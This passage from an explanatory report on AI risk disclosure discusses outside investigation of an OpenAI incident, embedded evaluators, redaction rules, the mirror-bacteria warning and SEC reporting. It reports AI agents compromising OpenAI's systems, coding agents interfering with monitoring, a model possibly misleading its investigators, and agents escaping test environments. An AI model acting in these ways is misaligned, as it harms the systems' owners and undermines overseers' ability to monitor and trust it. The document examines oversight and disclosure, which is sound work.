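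OpenAI chose the investigators, METR and Redwood, and set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the company had responded well. On those matters, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

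Three investigators had good but limited access to OpenAI. They spent six days there, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

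Time was a more serious constraint. Three people reading eight hours a day for the six days, at 300 words a minute, would get through about 2.6 million words. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a single transcript of four million tokens would have been too long for them to finish. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read for them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its investigators. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools they used "super, super unreliable".

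OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Its feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators received no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

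Unusually, the investigators admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, although they stood by their conclusions. Air-crash investigators with legal powers don't face this pressure because they don't need an invitation. In late July, just before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models and study the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal.

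### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigation that starts after an incident can't confirm a warning in time to prevent that incident. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies permanently embed outside evaluators, with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Supporters argue that testing only the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

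Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That business relationship conflicts with an open letter in which a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess.

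METR is a stronger choice. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR was getting employee-like access and would publish its own results. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
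| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions about one incident | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Talking to staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
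| What the company can cut | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Can evaluators explain the cuts? | In wording agreed with the company | Yes, without revealing what was cut | Yes, including how the cuts affect the conclusions |

The Anthropic terms apply only to METR and come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, and those at the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

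OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, whose team found the wiki incident, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

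*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of Apollo's terms that could matter a great deal for preliminary findings. If an employee tells Apollo about a danger, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

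The right to report a refusal is valuable because readers can't distinguish a clean report from a censored one if a company can hide both the evidence and the fact that it hid something. Under Apollo's terms, readers would at least know where the company had withheld something.

### What would a bluff cost?

Companies can also make a warning more credible by doing something that would be expensive if the warning were false. Suppose a company would gain $100 million in publicity and investment if people believed its false warning. If it has to delay a product for a month to convince them, and the delay costs $40 million, bluffing is still profitable. A three-month delay would cost $120 million, so the bluff would lose money.

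Delaying a product is good evidence that a company believes its own warning only when the delay costs it a lot. Holding back GPT-2 cost OpenAI little, while restricting Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic much more. Outsiders can't easily estimate that cost, though, because a company may have other reasons to wait. For example, a company that lacks the computers to serve more customers can present the shortage as caution.

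Admitting fault can also create legal risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident when the state sued OpenAI in November. But an admission is the strongest evidence of honesty when nobody else would have discovered the fault. OpenAI's October report on two coding agents that interfered with its monitoring is therefore better evidence of candour than its July statement, because no outside victim was about to reveal the interference. Even then, an honest account of a past incident doesn't show that the company's forecasts are right.

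Embedding outside evaluators makes a company's warning more credible if they can publish what they find, because an honest company has little to lose from their report and a bluffing one could be exposed. The right to edit the report matters more than the number of evaluators, since a company that can veto it can get good publicity for inviting them and still suppress their findings.

A company can get a similar effect by stating in advance what would prove its warning wrong. Suppose it would lose $500 million through lost trust and lawsuits if an outside test contradicted the warning. If the test would catch a bluff 90% of the time, a bluffing company faces an expected cost of $450 million. If the test would wrongly contradict an honest company 5% of the time, that company faces an expected cost of only $25 million, so it can afford to make a commitment that a bluffing company can't.

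A company should stake its reputation on its test result rather than on a disaster occurring, because even if it correctly estimates a 10% chance of disaster, there will be no disaster nine times out of ten. If a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, for example, the company could promise: "A government laboratory will repeat this test 40 times. If the model fails every time, we will withdraw the warning." Even if the true success rate were only 11%, the low end of the uncertainty range for that result, the chance of 40 failures in a row would be less than 1%.

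## What should be withheld, and from whom?

A company that lets outsiders check its warning has to decide how much to show them. It often has good reasons to withhold some details of a dangerous finding, but seldom has one to hide that the danger exists. Companies go wrong when they say nothing about a danger because some of its details should be withheld.

### The danger and the method

An information hazard is true information that could enable harm if it spread. Suppose a company finds that its AI model can break into a common type of hospital server. Publishing the statement "an AI model can break into some hospital servers" would help hospitals prepare and would help attackers very little. Publishing the commands the model used could let an attacker repeat the break-in the same evening. The company should publish the statement and give the commands only to the server's manufacturer.

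Sometimes just knowing that a danger exists can help an attacker. If the company names the server, attackers know where to look, so it should leave the name out until there is a fix. Reasonable people will disagree about such cases. At a US National Academies workshop, a speaker named Diggans called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company can publish withheld information later but can't take back what it has published. This is a strong reason to be cautious about publishing methods, but a weaker reason to stay silent about a danger, because the harm people suffer while the company waits may also be irreversible.

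Another problem arises when several groups have the same finding and each decides alone whether to publish. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Groups can reduce the risk by consulting one another before deciding.

### How far each reason goes

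| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the company should still disclose | When the reason ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information hazard | Steps that would help someone cause harm | The danger, unless naming it gives away the method | When the steps no longer help anyone, which may be never |
| Unpatched weakness | Which software has the flaw and how to exploit it | That models can find such flaws | When users have a fix |
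| Personal data | Names and private records | How many people the incident affected | Usually never |
| Trade secrets | How the company trained the model | What the model did, and how often | When competitors know the method |
| Continuing investigation | Disputed causes, and evidence that could alert a suspect | That something happened | On a date the company sets at the start |
| Effect on the share price | The news, while the company prepares to tell all investors at once | Everything that investors have a right to know | Within days |
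| Fear of panic | Almost nothing | The danger and what people can do | Immediately |

Trade secrecy is the easiest reason for companies to overuse, because almost any fact about a model might interest a competitor. The amount of computing power a model used in a test is a borderline case. It could reveal something about the model's design, but readers need it to judge how easily an attacker could get the same result. The company could publish a rough figure and give the exact one to the regulator.

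A company can also use an investigation as an excuse to withhold findings, since it decides when the investigation is over. It can disclose them sooner, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it reported that two coding agents had interfered with its monitoring, although it could not yet explain why.

### Do people panic?

Sociologists have studied fires, floods and earthquakes since the 1950s and have rarely found crowds fleeing without regard for anyone else, which is what managers who fear panic usually imagine. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, concluded that people flee in panic mainly when they think they are about to be trapped and an escape route is closing. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of such research in 2002 and called the rarity of panic one of its strongest findings. People in disasters are often terrified, but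 they usually still look for their families and help strangers.

Most of this research concerns dangers that people could see, so it may not apply fully to a warning about software. People can also cause trouble without panicking. If a company announces that its model can break into banks, customers might sensibly withdraw some cash, and a bank could run short if enough of them did. The company should therefore warn the banks and the central bank first, perhaps a day before the public, but it shouldn't hide the danger from customers indefinitely.

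Trying to prevent alarm has its own risks, as the false reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake showed.

### Who noticed the danger of mirror life?

In 2024, a group of biologists faced the question of what to withhold when they concluded that making mirror bacteria, a goal some of them had been working towards, could lead to a global disaster. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but if somebody did, immune systems might not recognise it, and the predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to digest it.

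Two chemists at Purdue University had warned of this in the 1990s, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. Few people pursued the warning because the technology seemed remote. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria. One of them, John Glass, later said no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room, as Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

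In the same year, the charity Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to research biological risks. Esvelt became worried about mirror life. In February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and they couldn't either.

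### Critics first, then officials

Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Some members' own work was at stake. Kate Adamala had shared one of the 2019 grants, and Glass had spent much of his career on synthetic cells. Another member, Vaughn Cooper, told Zimmer (2024) that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

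Scientists who conclude they should abandon their own project are more persuasive than outsiders who never liked it. But experts who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign the final paper, so the agreement among its 38 authors doesn't show how many other biologists would have agreed.

In the second half of 2024, while the group was writing up its findings, Relman briefed the White House, members of the defence community and the National Security Agency. Others in the group spoke to American research funders, the United Nations, and the governments of Britain and Singapore. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly. According to *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass briefed a committee of synthetic biology professionals from universities, industry and government a few weeks before publication. The committee had to keep the news secret until the findings were published.

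The scientists had time to consult privately for months because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium. An AI developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems can't take that long, but it can still ask an outside expert to check its analysis over a weekend.

### What the scientists published

On 12 December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. OpenAI used the same "could not rule out" phrasing about Astra two years later, but the biologists also explained their reasoning. They said that their analysis was uncertain, that most of them had started out sceptical, and that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They also said they would change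 their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria didn't give a probability of disaster. One of them, Michael Kay, said the group didn't have enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, note that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report that accompanied the article. Readers can't tell whether the scientists thought the chance of disaster was 1% or 50%. The missing probability matters less here than it did with Astra, because the scientists thought the world would lose little by never making mirror bacteria. Chemists can produce useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, in other ways. Even a low probability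 of disaster would therefore justify the warning.

Scientists published the 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* openly instead of giving it only to governments, and the report includes a section explaining why. The scientists don't think publicity is always the best response to a threat, but they had two reasons for it in this case.

The people most likely to create mirror bacteria were well-meaning researchers who didn't know about the danger, and they could stop only if somebody told them. Making a mirror bacterium within ten years would also take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so the report would give a malicious reader little to act on soon. Meanwhile, funders who knew about the danger could refuse to pay for the work, and governments could start monitoring the key materials.

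The American government's biosecurity board had given the opposite advice about experiments with bird flu in 2011. In *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*, Grant quotes its members as writing that the potential harm from publishing the results in full exceeded the benefits. Those experiments had already succeeded, so a skilled reader might have been able to repeat them. Publishing the full details of a danger is safer when readers are many years from being able to cause it.

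That safety may not last, since the report will still be available when the technology is better. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that new research to fill every gap in knowledge about mirror life could speed up its creation. It has listed questions that scientists can study without making the organisms easier to build.

### The response since 2024

Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells. Some large funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. More than 125 people attended an October 2025 meeting on the subject in Washington, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

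*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had neither set out policies on mirror life nor worked out how to explain it to the public. It recommends clear language, openness, careful analogies, different messages for different audiences, and preparation for objections and misunderstandings. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are spread around the world and a country that saw a rival working in secret might start its own programme.

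Some scientists still think the danger is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that it is too early for a broad moratorium on research that could lead to new medicines. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin puts the threat at about "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity. Other critics point out that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. They want experiments on mirror molecules to reduce the uncertainty.

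These objections are a benefit of publishing the evidence. If the group had only briefed governments, independent critics couldn't have examined its reasoning, and officials might have restricted useful research based only on the judgment of 38 people. The warning changed what some researchers and funders do, though that doesn't prove it was right.

### One finding in three versions

An AI company usually can't publish everything, but it can give each audience a version that supports the same conclusion. In the earlier example, a model took over a simulated hospital network in 2 of 10 attempts, and experts gave it a 10% chance of greatly helping a real attacker. Suppose the model also used an unpatched flaw in a real program.

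| Reader | Contains | Omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff with a need to know, such as testers, security engineers and the executive who will decide on release | Records of all ten attempts, including the steps; the program's name; test settings; each expert's estimate and reasons | Training methods that these staff don't need |
| Regulator | The 2-in-10 result; test conditions; the 10% estimate, the range of expert opinion and the main doubts; the program's name; who can use the model; current restrictions; a phone number and an offer to show the steps in person | Written steps of the attack; training methods; names of junior staff |
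| Public | The 2-in-10 result; the human director and the lack of defenders; the 10% estimate and why it may change; advice for hospitals; the name of the agency that has the fuller version; the kinds of detail left out; the date of the next report | The program's name until there is a fix; steps of the attack; training methods; individual experts' estimates |

All three versions give the success count, the estimate and the main weakness of the test. A member of the public can reach roughly the same view of the danger as the regulator without being able to repeat the attack. If the public version said only that the risk was "low", the company would be misleading people, even if it had a legitimate reason for removing each word.

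The company can test the public version by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the others and asking how likely the danger is. If that person says 1% and the regulator's version gives 10%, the company has cut too much.

### Rules for redacting risk reports

Anthropic produces its risk reports in three versions, two for staff and one for the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

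Readers of a Californian document should therefore know that something is missing. But "trade secret" is a broad category, and the statute doesn't appoint anyone to routinely compare the redacted version with the original. The company could remove the fact that its test network had no defenders, call it confidential, and face a challenge only if an official asked for the original.

An outside reader can close much of that gap. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy provided for outside experts to review unredacted or minimally redacted versions of its risk reports in some circumstances. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research played a similar role by telling readers that, except where noted, OpenAI's cuts to their report had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

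Reviewers can say this credibly only if they are free to say the opposite, as METR is under its later terms at Anthropic.

### What investors have a right to know

Listed companies also have to consider shareholders. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that the main test in American securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, is whether information is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts consider both its probability and its size. If a company worth $100 billion has a 5% chance of having to withdraw a product worth $20 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, or 1% of the company's value, which many investors would want to know about.

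A possible fall in the share price is a poor reason for secrecy, because news that would cause it is probably material. American law doesn't generally require a company to announce every material fact as soon as it learns it. But the company must report certain events within four business days and can't mislead investors in the meantime.

A listed company also can't tell favoured investors first. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that deliberately gives material information to analysts or to shareholders likely to trade on it must tell the public at the same time. The rule doesn't normally prevent a confidential notice to a regulator or a hospital, but other rules forbid people from trading on confidential information. When Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, for example, some of their employees could have learned of serious flaws in a listed company's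 software. Anyone who receives such a briefing should agree in writing to keep it secret and not to trade on it.

Companies preparing to go public have another reason for caution. American law restricts how they can promote their shares before a sale, and a warning about an extraordinarily capable model could look like promotion. Lawyers may respond by deleting the test results, which are the most useful part of the warning.

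Lawyers also like sentences such as "our models may behave in unexpected ways", which are always true and give investors almost no information. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports for 2024. They also cite an academic study that found companies such as Netflix and Salesforce described AI risks only in boilerplate terms.

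However, generic language can expose a company to lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that described a privacy failure as a possibility after the company had discovered one. A developer that writes "our agents could escape a test environment" after one has escaped could face a similar claim.

### Could the SEC govern AI?

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to define material AI incidents and make listed companies report them, as it has done for cyberattacks since 2023. They propose a dedicated entry on Form 8-K, which companies already use to report important events, and an annual section on how each company uses AI and manages the risks. They also want the SEC to prosecute misleading claims.

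Safety rarely came up in the 7,856 AI-related filings examined on that form from November 2022 to September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of the filings that contained enough text, and about two-thirds were positive. Companies mostly used the form to announce deals and results. They are unlikely to volunteer bad news there unless a specific rule requires it.

The cyberattack rule would be a useful model for disclosing a danger while withholding its method. A company has to report a material attack, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response if disclosed. Strauss and colleagues think companies now report attacks sooner and in a more comparable form.

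The proposal would cover few preliminary findings, though, because an incident counts only if it has a meaningful effect on the business. Strauss and colleagues prefer this standard to thresholds based on what a model can do. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified, since the damage was minor. A worrying test result wouldn't either, unless it threatened a product or the company's finances.

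Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The expected loss to shareholders is at most $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, which an investor might reasonably ignore.

Strauss and colleagues were writing when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and didn't have to file these reports. They proposed making it harder for large companies to stay private, partly by reversing a 2012 law that raised the number of shareholders a company could have before it had to register from 500 to 2,000. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought it under the existing rules. A private developer with an equally dangerous model can still avoid them, so disclosure to investors can supplement safety reporting but not replace it.

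### Stopping the abuse of secrecy

A company should attach a short note to each redaction. In the hospital example, it might read: "We removed the program's name because the flaw has no fix. The state's AI office has read the full text. We will review this redaction on 12 April 2027."

When a company withholds part of a finding, it should give a specific reason so that readers can judge whether the omission makes sense. "Security" is too vague, because it could refer to an attack method or an embarrassing email. If even the specific reason would reveal the dangerous information, the company can leave it out of the public version and give it to an outside reader.

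The outside reader should see the whole text and be able to say publicly whether the cuts change its conclusions. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss that reader for an unwelcome answer. Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards made up of a developer's own safety and security staff, along with private archives that record when the company made each finding. Both would help the company decide carefully, but an internal board can't reassure outsiders who distrust the company. (Publishing a hash of the full text would at least stop the company from rewriting it unnoticed.)

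A review date keeps information from being withheld after the reason for withholding it has passed. The American biosecurity board first objected to the bird flu papers but changed its advice about three months later, in March 2012, after seeing revised versions and hearing more about the benefits of the research. Both papers then appeared in full. A company could review its decision to withhold the name of a vulnerable program after 90 days, and its decision to withhold an attack method once a year.

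At the review, the company should also have to publish any redacted text unless it renews that redaction in writing. If the text stayed hidden until someone asked for it, a manager could keep an embarrassing finding secret by doing nothing. Attack methods and personal data should stay redacted until the outside reader approves their release, because publishing them after a missed deadline could hurt people.
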